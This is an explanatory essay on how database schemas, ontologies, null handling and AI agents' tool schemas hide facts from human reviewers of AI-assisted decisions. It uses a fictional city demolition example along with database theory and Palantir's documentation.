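# How data schemas and ontologies limit what overseers of AI-assisted decisions can notice

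## What are schemas and ontologies, and where do they sit in an AI-assisted decision?

A schema formally describes the kinds of things a database covers, the details it stores about each, and the values it accepts. An ontology is a schema that also states what its categories mean and how they relate, so that people and programs can share it. Most people who depend on schemas and ontologies never see them. They matter for oversight because an AI system that recommends a decision and the person who approves it often work from the same data, so a fact that has no place in the schema may reach neither of them.

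Suppose a city wants to clear disused buildings and uses an AI agent (a language model that acts in steps by calling software tools) to recommend which ones to demolish. An official, the reviewer, approves or rejects each recommendation. The agent works from a table of buildings that someone has reported as empty. Three of its rows look like this:

| id | address | use | owner | last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
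| 17 | 4 Canal Street | storage | Orme Haulage | May 2026 |
| 18 | 11 Canal Street | storage | J. Pell | August 2019 |
| 19 | 2 Foundry Road | teaching | City | March 2026 |

The "use" column takes exactly one of three values: dwelling, storage or teaching. The agent sensibly lists storage buildings first, because a mistaken report does the least harm where nobody sleeps or studies. Building 17 is a half-empty warehouse with a weekend school in two rooms on the upper floor. The surveyor correctly entered it as storage, but the column can't also record the school.

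### The parts of a schema

Chen (1976), in *The Entity-Relationship Model*, set out much of the vocabulary that database designers still use. An entity, in Chen's account, is a thing that one can distinctly identify, such as building 17. An entity type is the category it belongs to, here "building". A field is a named slot for one attribute of an entity, and the table has five of them. Chen treats an attribute as a mathematical function from a set of entities to a set of permitted values, so the field that matters here is

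use: Building → {dwelling, storage, teaching}

A function returns one value for each input, so the warehouse with the school upstairs must be recorded as either storage or teaching to enter the table. But Chen's definition lets a field return a fixed combination of values, such as a first name and a surname, so the city could have asked for a main use and a secondary one.

A relation is a recorded connection between entities. If the city kept owners as an entity type, "owns" would be a relation between Orme Haulage and building 17, but the owner is currently text in a column. Relations can have fields too. Chen's example is the share of an employee's time that goes to a project, which describes the employee and the project together. The days a school meets in a building, such as "Saturdays and Sundays", are the same kind of fact. To record them, the city would need an entity type for schools,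 a relation such as "meets in", and a field on that relation for the days. Chen leaves such choices to an administrator and accepts that no database can record everything about the things it covers.

The entity types, fields, relations and permitted values make up the city's schema. *Data Overdose?* (2025), a paper on building structured data from extracted facts, describes schemas as blueprints for how data should be organised and ontologies as also defining what the terms mean. The city's schema permits the word "storage", and an ontology would add a definition, perhaps "the use that takes up most of the floor area".

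The same data could also be stored as a knowledge graph, which *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines as a graph whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Building 17 and Orme Haulage would each be a node, joined by an edge marked "owns". Maintainers of a graph can put off settling its schema, so a clerk could add a node for the weekend school and an edge marked "meets in" without redesigning anything. This flexibility helps the reviewer only if somebody adds the edge and the agent's tools query it.

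### From the building to the decision

The surveyor visits 4 Canal Street on a Wednesday and finds pallets. The caretaker mentions the weekend classes, and the surveyor notes them in the margin of the form. A clerk then types the form into the buildings register, which has no place for margin notes, so the classes are recorded only on paper.

The city's education office has its own list of schools, with an entry at "4 Canal St (upper floor)". An ontology layer combines the two sources. This is software that presents data from many sources to users and AI agents as typed objects, links and permitted actions. The software company Palantir sells one, and its *Ontology building* describes the work as mapping existing sources into objects, properties and links. Before the school can be linked to building 17, someone must match the two addresses. This is an example of entity resolution, which means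 deciding which records from different sources describe the same thing. If the match fails, the school stays in the education office's list and is not linked to building 17.

If the match succeeds, the records go on to data fusion. Bleiholder and Naumann (2008), in *Data fusion*, define this as merging several records of one real-world object into a single, consistent and clean record. Bizer (2024), in the lecture slides *Web Data Integration*, gives an example of fusion working well. The first record has a Chris Miller at Bardon Street, Melville, with no date of birth. The second has a Christian Miller, born on 20 December 1982, at 7 Bardon St., "Melwille". The fused record takes the correct spelling of the town from the first and the birth date and house number from the second.

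The same procedure goes wrong for building 17. One source lists its use as "storage" and the other as "teaching", but the field holds only one value, so the software records a conflict and resolves it, for example by keeping the value from the more recent survey. Both values were true, and they appeared to conflict only because of the rule of one use per building.

The agent comes next, and it reads the layer through its tools. Each tool has a tool schema, which describes the inputs and outputs the tool permits. A tool that returns only id, address and use will leave out the survey date, even though the layer contains it. The agent then writes a line or two of justification. For building 17, it could accurately write "No occupants recorded", but a hurried reader will take that to mean the building has no occupants.

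The reviewer's screen shows the recommendation, the justification and the row. If the reviewer checks the justification against the row, they will match, because the agent wrote the justification from the row. A warehouse with a school in it looks the same on the screen as one without. A reviewer who lives near Canal Street may know about the classes, and any reviewer can telephone the owner, but nothing on the screen gives a reason to call about building 17 rather than the forty other warehouses on the list.

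Facts can be lost even at the decision itself. Suppose the reviewer does know about the school and rejects the demolition. If the system stores the verdict but has no field for the reason, building 17 will come up for review again next year before a different official. Later overseers, meaning anyone responsible for checking the decisions or the system, including auditors and courts, will have to work from the same incomplete record.

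### Ontological commitment

Vendors tend to describe these layers generously. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?*, which sketches a similar arrangement with a human analyst giving final review, calls the underlying representation "full-fidelity". Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) argue in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* that no representation of the natural world can have full fidelity. In their account, a representation is a surrogate that lets a person or program reason about a thing without handling the thing itself. Every surrogate omits some attributes of the original, so only the original is a completely accurate representation of itself.

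Whoever picks a representation is therefore also deciding what to see in the world and how to see it. Davis and colleagues call these decisions ontological commitments, and compare them to strong glasses that bring part of the world into focus and blur the rest. They do not mean this as a complaint, since the world is too complicated to take in whole. A table that recorded everything about every building would be useless for choosing between them.

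Commitments also build up in layers. Their example is INTERNIST, an early program for medical diagnosis. Its designers first chose to represent knowledge as prototypes, then decided that the prototypes would be diseases grouped by organ system, and then had to decide whether conditions such as alcoholism and chronic fatigue syndrome counted as diseases. Similarly, the city chose a table, then buildings as the rows, then three values for "use". The choice of rows contributed as much to the problem with the weekend school as the list of three values, which is the more obvious cause. If each row had stood for a room, allowing only one use per row would have been nearly harmless.

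Davis and colleagues also write that "sound reasoning cannot save us", because if the model of the world is wrong, some conclusions will be wrong however carefully anyone draws them. An agent that reasons flawlessly from "storage buildings have no one in them" and "building 17 is a storage building" will recommend demolishing building 17 even if it is actually a school. This argument covers only reasoning that stays inside the representation, so it doesn't apply to an agent or reviewer who can go and look at the building. It also doesn't show how often such errors occur, and the same paper allows that a well-chosen representation may reduce error for a particular task, perhaps to zero. The argument therefore shows that careful reasoning can't cure a bad schema, but it isn't a case against schemas in general.

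Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, also uses the phrase "ontological commitment", but for something more like a contract. The paper defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", a definition that computer scientists still repeat. A conceptualization is a simplified view of the world adopted for a purpose. For a system built on an ontology, what exists "is exactly that which can be represented". Ontological commitments are agreements about the objects and relations that programs will exchange. A program keeps to them if its behaviour is consistent with the shared definitions, though Gruber concedes in a footnote that the programmers are the ones who really commit. Such an agreement guarantees consistency but not completeness.

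In the demolition example, the register, the ontology layer, the agent and the screen all use "storage" in the same way, and every automatic check on the value will pass. All four systems are repeating one entry, so their agreement is no evidence that the entry includes everything important, though a reviewer may mistake it for four systems confirming one another.

*Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) also proposes a way to avoid the trap, which is to design ontologies that make as few claims about the world as their purpose requires. One of its worked examples resembles the city's problem. A first draft defines a physical quantity as a number plus a unit, where the unit must come from a fixed list of seven that includes the metre, second and kilogram. Gruber rejects the draft, partly because the list has nothing to do with what a quantity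 is and partly because nobody can add to it. The revised version makes "unit of measure" a class of its own, open to new members. The city could do the same with "use", but an agent with a simple rule about storage would then encounter uses that nobody had planned for.

### Categories and leftovers

The three permitted values are a small classification system. In *Sorting Things Out*, the sociologists Bowker and Star (1999) list three properties of an ideal classification: consistent principles, categories that exclude one another, and complete coverage. No working system they examined had all three. The city's list fails on exclusion, because building 17 belongs in two categories, and on coverage, because a disused chapel belongs in none. Each category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider both unavoidable and an ethical choice. The reasons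 behind a category can be mundane. The first International Classification of Diseases had about 200 diseases because that was how many would fit on the census sheets of the day.

Designers usually deal with misfits through residual categories such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes these as a way of discarding information that somebody has judged irrelevant or outside the system's scope. That judgement is often based on counts. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 residual categories for jobs too rare to list separately, and Star points out that this rule puts a prime minister in one of them. Weekend schools in warehouses are rare too, and a statistician could easily justify leaving them off the city's list. The city's table, however, has no "other" box, so the surveyor had to choose a listed category, and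 the row does not show that a choice was made. With an "other" box, the reviewer could at least have seen that something about the building did not fit.

### Schema gap, data error and override

All three buildings in the table are occupied, and a demolition crew could end up outside any of them. The three cases are different failures, though a newspaper might well call each one a database failure.

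A schema gap occurs when no field, category or relation can hold a fact that matters, such as Building 17's weekend school. A data error occurs when the schema can hold a fact but the record has it wrong or out of date. Building 18's owner turned it into flats in 2023, and the schema permits the value "dwelling", but nobody has been back since the 2019 survey to enter it. An override occurs when people see a correct record or warning and set it aside. Building 19's row contains "teaching", but the reviewer who read it assumed that the classes had moved elsewhere and approved the demolition.

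A new survey would save the people in building 18. It would not help building 17, where a careful surveyor would find the pallets and write "storage" again, and a check of the table's accuracy would find no errors. Building 17 needs a change to the schema and then a round of data collection, because a new field starts out empty. Finding the problem takes a schema audit, which examines what the schema can and cannot express rather than whether its entries are accurate. Neither remedy would help building 19, where more fields would only give the reviewer more to disregard. There the city needs a rule about who may approve the demolition of a teaching building, or a second signature.

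Real cases will not always be this easy to classify. If the city's ontology defines use by floor area, "storage" is a true entry for building 17 and the fault lies in the schema. If the manual tells surveyors to enter "teaching" wherever there are pupils, the same entry is a data error. If there is no manual, nobody can say which it is. One failure can also cause another. A surveyor who finds the door locked and has no value for "unknown" will probably guess. And if an official had read and filed a neighbour's letter about the children at 4 Canal Street, building 17 would also be a case of override.

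## Can it be proved that a schema hides something from a reviewer?

Yes, because if two states of the world produce the same database contents, nobody who sees only the database can tell them apart.

If two states of the world produce identical contents, a person or program that sees only the contents and follows a fixed rule will give the same answer in both. When the correct answer is "yes" in one state and "no" in the other, that answer is wrong in at least one of them. Guessing doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who answers "yes" with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p when the truth is "yes" and with probability p when it is "no", so the two error rates always add up to one. More time, more care or a better AI model can't lower that sum.

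Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, built a theory of data quality on the same idea. They treat recording as a mapping from the possible states of the world to the possible states of the database. The representation is proper if every real state maps to a database state and no two real states map to the same one. A customer system that accepts only American addresses has no state for a customer with a foreign address, a fault they call incompleteness. A system with one telephone field, and no way to mark the number as home or office, records two different real states identically, which they call ambiguity. They class both as design faults, separate from data errors, which they call "garbling".

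In the demolition example, the disused chapel is a case of incompleteness and the weekend school at 4 Canal Street is a case of ambiguity. Both are schema gaps, but ambiguity is harder to catch. A clerk entering a Canadian address soon finds that the form won't accept it, but the clerk who types "storage" gets no error message.

### What the "use" field can and cannot answer

Nash, Segoufin and Vianu (2010), in *Views and Queries*, give the exact version for databases. A query is a question that one puts to a database. A view is the result of one or more queries, which somebody sees in place of the whole. A view V determines a query Q if, for any two databases D1 and D2,

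V(D1) = V(D2) implies Q(D1) = Q(D2).

To apply this to the city, imagine a fuller database that lists every use of every building and marks the main one. The city's register is a view of that database which keeps only the main use. The query is "Is anyone taught here?", and two versions of building 17 settle the matter:

| Building 17 | Fuller database | Register | Is anyone taught here? |
|---|---|---|---|
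| with the school | storage (main), teaching | storage | yes |
| without the school | storage (main) | storage | no |

Because the register entries match but the answers differ, this one pair proves that the register does not determine the answer. The register does determine the answer to "What is the building's main use?", so whether a schema hides something depends on the question.

A view that fails the test may still support part of an answer. Nash and colleagues describe the "certain answers" to a query, those that hold in every database that could have produced the view. Suppose the register's entries are all correct and someone asks which buildings have teaching in them. Building 19 is a certain answer, because its entry is "teaching". Buildings 17 and 18 are not, but nobody can rule them out either. An accurate screen would show "yes" for building 19 and "cannot tell" for the other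 two. An ordinary search of the register returns only building 19, which looks like a "no" for the rest.

Unlike a reviewer, a privacy engineer wants published data to leave some questions unanswerable. Nash and colleagues point out that anyone who publishes part of a database needs to check that the published views don't determine the answers to secret queries. The "use" field would pass that check if the weekend school were the secret, even though nobody in the city meant to hide the school.

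Passing the test means less for a reviewer than failing it, because determinacy guarantees that the information is present but not that anyone can extract it. For finite databases, with views and queries written in first-order logic (roughly, statements built from "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some"), Nash and colleagues prove that a language able to extract the answer in every determined case must be able to express every computable query. A screen could therefore contain enough information to answer a question even though none of the reviewer's search tools can answer it.

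No program can run the test in all cases. Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2015), in *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, proved this even for conjunctive queries, which look for rows that meet several conditions at once. Their proof allowed infinite databases, but in 2016 they extended the result to finite ones, the only kind a city has. *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy* (2018) proves a similar result for queries that follow chains of links through a graph, a common way to search knowledge graphs.

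Despite these results, an auditor can often prove that a schema hides the answer to a question, but may be unable to prove that it doesn't. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (2024) shows that a procedure can decide whether the answer is hidden for views that only filter rows and drop columns. The city's register is such a view, since it keeps the rows marked "main" and drops the mark. For other views, a program can still search through pairs of larger and larger databases. It will eventually find a finite pair like the one in the table if one exists, but if none does, the search never ends.

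### How much the field leaves out

A building with at least one of three uses can have any of 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations of them, but the field allows only three values. However the surveyors assign those values, at least two of the seven combinations must share one. For ten buildings, there are 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 possible combinations of uses but only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of entries. The gap can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Recording a building's uses takes up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, and the field can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

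Under the main-use rule, the overlap is larger than that minimum. "Storage" fits four combinations: storage alone, storage with dwelling, storage with teaching, and all three. If all ten rows contain "storage", they fit 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states of the world, and only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of those have no teaching in any building. These are counts of possibilities, not probabilities. Most warehouses contain no school, so a reviewer who knows this will usually guess right.

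Database theorists compare schemas by their relative information capacity. In *The Use of Information Capacity in Schema Integration and Translation*, Miller, Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan (1993) say that one schema dominates another if every possible content of the second can be stored in the first without two different contents ending up the same. In their example, a table of employees' numbers, names, salaries and ages dominates one that leaves out the ages. *Relative Information Capacity of Simple Relational Database Schemata* (Hull, 1984) states the condition as a round trip, in which data translated into the other schema and back must return unchanged. *On the generic information capacity of relational schemas with a single binary relation* (Groz, Hidders and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting is a quick way to prove that no such round trip exists, because if the destination has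 fewer possible contents than the source, some of the source's contents must end up the same.

Groz and colleagues returned to Hull's programme after what they describe as forty dormant years, and one of their results applies almost exactly to the city's mistake. They compared all 20 schemas that consist of one two-column table with two common kinds of rule. One kind is a key, which forbids two rows from having the same entry in a chosen column. The "use" field amounts to a table of buildings and uses with a key on the building, and that table has strictly less capacity than the same table without the key. The rule "one use per building" therefore causes the loss, and the city could keep its list of three permitted uses.

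Adding tick-boxes would help the city only up to a point. A "has a school" box would reveal the school at building 17, but no fixed number of boxes can record which organisation meets in which building once there are enough of both. Groz and colleagues calculate that, with n things to describe, a table of pairs can be filled in 2^(n²) ways, but k yes-or-no lists in only 2^(kn). For ten things and three lists, that is 2¹⁰⁰ against 2³⁰.

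How much information a view of a database can acceptably lose depends on its use. Miller and colleagues show that querying through a view requires only that each state of the database yield one state of the view, so the view may lose any amount of information. Seeing the whole database through the view requires a lossless mapping, and updating the database through it requires an exact match in both directions. A reviewer's screen that answers only the questions its designers planned for meets the weakest of these standards, which is too low if the reviewer is supposed to raise questions that nobody planned for.

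A schema can also have capacity that is of no use to a reader. Groz and colleagues repeat an example of Hull's in which a pair of numbers (x, y) is stored as the single number 2^x · 3^y, so (4, 2) becomes 144. No information is lost, since 144 factorises in only one way, but a person reading a column of such numbers would learn very little. The city's "owner" column presents a more ordinary version of this problem. It accepts any text, so a conscientious clerk could type "Orme Haulage (school upstairs)". The database would then record the school, and the counts above, which cover only the "use" field, would understate what the table holds. An agent that filters on "use" would still miss the school.

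### Repairing one gap and finding the next

The city can repair the gap with a separate table that has a row for each use of each building:

| building | use |
|---|---|
| 17 | storage |
| 17 | teaching |

This table can represent all seven combinations, so the warehouse with a school no longer looks like the warehouse without one. But if a programmer just copies the old register across, building 17 gets a single row, "storage". That copy is lossless by Hull's test, because anyone could rebuild the old register from it, but it contains nothing that the old register didn't.

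Suppose a surveyor does add the row for teaching, but the school moves out a year later and a clerk deletes the row. Building 17 now looks the same as a warehouse that never had a school, and an auditor can't tell from the table whether there were pupils in the building on the day a reviewer approved its demolition. Over twelve monthly surveys, one building could go through 7¹² = 13,841,287,201 sequences of uses, but a table of current uses shows only which of the seven uses came last.

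Start and end dates on each row would fix this, provided that changes are recorded properly. *Information Systems as Representations*, by Recker, Indulska and colleagues, reviews a theory by Yair Wand and Ron Weber that includes conditions for a system to keep up with change. One condition is that events must enter the system in the order they happened. If the letter saying the school has left a building arrives before the letter saying it has moved in, and the clerk processes each on the day it comes, the table ends up listing the school in a building it has left.

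Even a dated table would not show that the classes meet only at weekends, which a demolition crew would need to know. The city could add days of the week, but then someone would find another question that the table lacks the data to answer. Davis and colleagues point out that every representation omits something, so this process has no natural end and somebody has to decide where to stop.

### How "not recorded" turns into "no"

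The new table is missing the school until a surveyor adds the row for teaching. Under the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) named in *On Closed World Data Bases*, software treats any fact that does not follow from the database as false, while under the open-world assumption it treats such a fact as unknown.

Reiter's example has four teachers, three students and a table of four rows that shows who teaches whom. Teachers a and b teach student B. If asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d. Under the open-world assumption the answer is nobody, because the table does not state that c or d does not teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the other eight pairs as negative facts, and in a large database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption makes those entries unnecessary, and ordinary database software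 uses it by default.

Reiter acknowledged that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain", but thought this reasonable for most applications. The paper's other example is an airline database, where a missing entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse means that there is no such flight. An airline can reasonably assume this because it schedules the flights itself. But a city doesn't schedule weekend schools, and learns about them only if a surveyor asks. When an agent requests all buildings without teaching, the software returns every building that has no row for teaching, including buildings nobody has checked.

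The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions when knowledge is partial. Suppose a clerk knows that a weekend school meets in building 17 or building 18, but not which. Neither "17 has a school" nor "18 has a school" follows from that, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts what the clerk knows. Reiter proves that this contradiction cannot arise if the database contains no either-or statements about positive facts. A designer can therefore keep the rule consistent by refusing such entries, but then the clerk has nowhere to record a warning that could have stopped both demolitions. A companion assumption, which Reiter (1981) calls domain closure in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, is that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Under this assumption, a school without an entry does not exist.

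Designers can mark some gaps with a null, a placeholder for a missing value. A null may mean that nobody knows the value, that the field doesn't apply, or that nobody has filled it in yet. In SQL, the standard query language, comparing a null with anything gives "unknown", and a filter keeps only the rows where the comparison is true. If the city had a "teaching" field with a null for building 17, searches for "yes" and "no" would both miss the building. An agent that fetches the "yes" buildings and treats all others as safe to demolish would count building 17 among the safe ones. Still, a null gives a reviewer something to ask about. When the schema lacks the field altogether, as in the original register, there is nowhere to put a null, so the row for building 17 looks complete.

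The same ambiguity affects AI agents that query knowledge graphs. Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, describe a medical agent that searches for contraindications between two drugs and gets an empty result. If the list of contraindications is complete, the agent may conclude that there are none. Otherwise it may conclude only that nobody has recorded one. The agent receives the same empty result in both cases. Publishers can resolve this by declaring particular relations complete, as the city might do for main uses but not for teaching. Payne and colleagues observe that many real knowledge graphs lack such declarations. An agent that assumes completeness anyway may write "no classes at this address", and a reviewer will have no reason to read that as a remark about the survey. (Whether people tend to notice omissions of this kind is a question for psychology,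 which a later section takes up.)

Some designers extend the closed-world reading from the data to the schema. Clarke, Burton-Jones and Weber, in *Ontological and Logical Quality of CM Grammars*, construct a diagram language on the principle that "the absence of a claim is a claim of absence". If a diagram in this language shows pupils as a property of schools and not of warehouses, it also means that warehouses have no pupils. The principle gives every diagram in the language a definite meaning, but in the city's case the claim about warehouses would be false.

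### Four defects of a modelling language

Wand and Weber proposed in 1993 to check modelling languages, such as the notation of boxes and lines in which designers draw schemas, against a list of the kinds of thing that exist. Clarke and colleagues restate the four ways in which the two can fail to match. A schema is itself a small language in which clerks describe buildings, so the definitions carry over:

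| Defect | Definition | Example in the city's register |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | A kind of thing has no term | No entry can express a part-time school |
| Overload | One term covers several kinds of thing | "Owner" holds the landlord in some rows and the tenant in others |
| Redundancy | Several terms cover one kind of thing | Some clerks enter "teaching" under "use", others tick a "school site" box |
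| Excess | A term matches nothing | A "class B" code survives from an old system and nobody knows its meaning |

Only deficit and overload destroy information in the sense of the proof. With redundancy, two different entries stand for one state of affairs, and a reader who knows both can recover it. Clarke and colleagues drop redundancy from the defects that make a language unclear, arguing that each term still has a clear meaning and any confusion comes from how people use it. That confusion matters for oversight, because an agent that filters on "use" will miss every school that a clerk recorded with the tick-box. Excess loses no information either, but an agent may mistake "class B" for evidence about a building.

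The result of such a check depends on which things are assumed to exist. Wand and Weber took their list from the philosopher Mario Bunge, and critics say they gave too little reason for this choice. Recker and colleagues, including Weber, examined 365 papers that use the theory and report that its success is still unclear. The tests they count include 38 laboratory experiments, 29 of which used only students. The four defects are therefore better evidence of where to look in a schema than of how much a defect found there will harm a reviewer.

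### Where the proof stops

The impossibility applies only to someone confined to the representation, as in Davis and colleagues' argument about reasoning. A reviewer who telephones the owner gets a second view of the building, and the two views together may settle the question. Nash and colleagues recall the notion of a view complement, a second view that restores everything the original view loses. A reviewer rarely needs that much, and for building 17 the education office's list of schools is enough.

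Determinacy is also all or nothing. If one of the city's forty-one warehouses has a school in it, a reviewer who always answers "no school" is right about forty of them. The proof shows that the reviewer can't be certain about building 17, but it doesn't measure the risk, which depends on how common such schools are and how much harm a mistake would do.

Most importantly, the same proof works for any lost distinction, whether or not it matters to a reviewer. The proof that the register fails to determine the colour of a building's front door is the same as the one for the school. Wand and Wang deliberately set this problem aside by assuming that the requirements capture what users want and that the system serves the people whose view of the world went into its design. But a reviewer of demolitions may have inherited a register designed for tax assessors.

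Someone had to think of a school in a warehouse, and describe a fuller database with a place to record it, before they could write down the pair of worlds that proved the gap. An auditor can use determinacy to confirm a suspicion about a schema, but will usually have to get the suspicion from someone like the caretaker at 4 Canal Street.

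## How does the ontology layer determine what an AI agent can read and do?

An AI agent in an ontology layer reads and changes data by calling tools that people build from the schema. The tools cannot return a fact that has no field, and the agent cannot carry out a step that nobody has defined as an action. Palantir's public documentation covers each stage in enough detail to trace the city's demolition case through it, though it describes what the software allows, not what any particular customer has set up.

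### From rows to objects

Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, last updated in March 2026, describes the company's data platform in text that users can paste into an AI agent's conversation. Foundry turns each row of a source table into an object, each column into a property (a field) and each relationship into a link (a relation). Row 17 of the buildings register becomes a Building object with "storage" as its use. The surveyor's note about the weekend classes was never in a row, so it does not become an object or a property.

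The platform could record the school. A property can be a list of values (an array), so "use" could contain both "storage" and "teaching". A link can also be backed by an object with its own properties, where the city could record "Saturdays and Sundays". Whoever maps the register decides whether to use these features, and copying the columns unchanged takes the least work.

Quality checks can then preserve the old columns. Foundry lets builders (the people who configure it) set rules for the data, such as a permitted range, and can stop an update that breaks one. If a builder requires "use" to be one of the three listed values, the check will accept "storage" and reject "storage, school upstairs", even though the second entry is more informative.

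Once the mapping is done, the agent can look up every storage building on Canal Street, but it can't look up which buildings have people in them at weekends because no property or link records that.

### Matching the school to the building

The education office's list does contain the school, so the city's best hope is to match that entry to building 17. In *Entity Resolution / Fuzzy Matching*, a thread on Palantir's user forum, a user named ally asked how to match records between systems and received two suggestions. A language model could pick the closest match, or the system could join records whose Levenshtein distance is small, meaning that few single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions are needed to turn one piece of text into the other.

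Raw edit distance can work badly on addresses. "4 Canal Street" and "4 Canal St (upper floor)" are the same place but 13 edits apart, while "4 Canal Street" and "11 Canal Street" are only 2 edits apart. A threshold loose enough to find the school would also merge the two buildings. A competent engineer would standardise the addresses first but would still need some threshold or judgement. Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication* advises weighing the harm of a false merge against that of a missed match. For the city, a missed match is much worse because it could put a demolition crew outside a school, whereas a false merge attaches a school to an empty warehouse and wastes a telephone call.

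The official review of an attempted bombing found a missed match of this kind. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. According to the White House's published summary of its review (January 2010), a misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name at first led the State Department to believe that he had no valid visa, when he did. This was a data error, not a schema gap, because the schema could hold both his name and his visa. According to the same summary, the misspelling should not be given too much weight, because officials would have revoked the visa only if the intelligence agencies had combined their separate reports about him and placed him on a watchlist, which they had not done.

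Software handles false merges better than missed matches. Palantir's *Object resolution basics* explains that merged objects keep their separate histories, so a user can separate them after a mistake. When a match is missed, the records have no link between them. An agent that follows links from building 17 will therefore not return the school, though one that can also search the schools by address might still find it.

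### Tools and their schemas

Most agents act through function calling. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a tool schema. To use a tool, the model replies with its name and a value for each input, and ordinary software checks the call, runs it and passes back the result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a specification Anthropic released in 2024, as a standard interface through which models discover and call external tools. The protocol makes tools easier to share between agents, but a tool's developers still decide what its schema leaves out.

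Tap Health's *Tools*, the documentation for a health company's agents, describes a tool for logging meals that takes a meal type from a fixed list (breakfast, lunch or dinner) and requires a list of dishes. A sandwich at four in the afternoon fits none of the three types, so the agent must leave the type blank, which this schema allows, or pick the nearest one. If the user had lunch but can't remember what it was, the agent must send an empty list of dishes, if the software accepts one, or guess. Fixed lists and required fields therefore encourage agents to enter approximate or invented data.

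In Palantir's software, a builder chooses an agent's tools from a menu. Palantir's *Tools* lists an object query tool, which lets the model filter, count and inspect objects and follow their links, but only for object types the builder has added. The builder can also restrict which properties the model sees. The stated reason is efficiency, since fewer properties use fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes). A builder who drops "last survey" to save tokens would hide the age of building 18's entry from the agent, and would have no reason to think of this as a safety decision. A "View reasoning" button shows users how the model reached its response, but it would not list the properties the builder left out.

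Agents on the platform can sometimes read more than typed objects. Palantir's *Getting started* explains that builders can attach documents to a chatbot, and these could include a scan of the surveyor's form with its margin note. Palantir also documents an agent, AIP Analyst, that can open the dataset behind an object type, where it might find columns that nobody mapped. How much the schema limits an agent therefore depends on how the agent is configured, and a reviewer who doesn't know this can't judge what the agent could have found.

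### What happens to an identifier outside the ontology

Chethan, who works for Siemens, built analytics tools for simulated factories and at first let the agent enter any text as a workstation's name. A user asked about defects at the bonding station of an aerospace production line. The agent searched for "BOND-1", a plausible name, but the line's six stations are called S1 to S6 and bonding is S4, so the search found no rows. The agent reported that the station had no defects and excellent quality, when it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

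Chethan's remedy is a check between the agent and the database:

resolve(param, ontology_version) → Node | Error(valid_set)

An identifier either matches an entry in the current version of the ontology or produces an error that lists the valid entries. An agent that enters "BOND-1" now gets an error listing S1 to S6, tries again with S4, and receives the defect reports. Two further operations add context about the station, such as its fault codes and applicable regulations, and label the result with the ontology version used.

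To measure the effect, Chethan put 72 questions to the language model Qwen3-32B, 12 for each of six simulated industries. With free-text inputs, the model invented identifiers in 31 of the 72 calls, or 43%, and only 14 calls gave correct results. With inputs limited to the ontology's entries, it invented none and all 72 calls were correct. In the free-text condition, 27 results were empty. The paper's table counts these as queries with valid identifiers, separate from the 31 inventions, but its text includes them in the 31. Chethan acknowledges that a fixed list of station names, without an ontology, would probably have prevented most of the inventions. The 43% rate comes from one model, and a newer one might well invent fewer identifiers.

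The check cannot distinguish a station that the model invented from a real one that nobody has entered. Suppose workers redo faulty bonds at a repair bench that is missing from the ontology. A question about the bench would produce the same error and the same six options, and if the agent then chose S4, it would return real figures about the wrong place. This problem could not have arisen in Chethan's experiment, because the files that supplied the valid identifiers also generated the simulated factories. The paper concedes that in an old factory with inherited names and undocumented systems, someone would have to discover the ontology before any software could enforce it.

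### What an agent can propose

To change anything, an agent needs an action type, which defines a set of edits, the inputs they need and the conditions for submitting them. Palantir lets administrators lock objects so that people and agents can edit them only through such actions. If the city has defined "approve demolition" and "postpone demolition", the agent can fill in either. It can also write "someone should visit on a Saturday" in its reply, but the system can't schedule the visit, assign it or mark it as overdue unless a builder has created an action for visits.

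Palantir's *Submission criteria* covers the conditions. Its example is an airline that wants only flight controllers to change the aircraft on a flight, and only to an aircraft still in operation. One condition tests whether the user belongs to the flight controllers' group, and another tests whether the aircraft's operating status is "Yes". Anyone who fails a condition sees a message explaining why.

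Building 19 needed a rule of this kind, such as one requiring that the building's use is not "teaching" or that the user belongs to a group of senior officials. The software would then block an ordinary reviewer. It would not block the demolition of building 17, because each condition compares recorded values and that building's recorded use is "storage". A clerk could not get round this by attaching a scan of the surveyor's form to the request, because submission criteria do not support attachments.

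However, conditions can test whether a property is empty. The city could add a property for weekend use and block every demolition until someone had filled it in, but only if someone first thought to record weekend use. With that rule, missing information would stop a demolition, whereas it had no effect in the original register.

A builder can let an agent's actions run automatically or require a user to confirm them first. According to a reply in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a thread on Palantir's forum, when confirmation is required the agent fills in the action's inputs and asks the user to confirm. The reviewer therefore starts from a completed form with the fields that the action type defines. In the fictional company that Palantir uses as its main example, agents can by default only prepare certain actions for a person to review, though the company may later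 let trusted agents complete them alone.

### What permissions hide

Permissions determine which of the remaining data a given user or agent sees. Palantir's *Object and property security policies* describes two levels of restriction. A user barred from an object does not see it at all, while a user barred only from a property sees the object with a null in place of that property's value. In the page's example, a table of airline passengers, some staff can see a passenger's seat but not the name or address, and only cleared staff can see VIPs at all.

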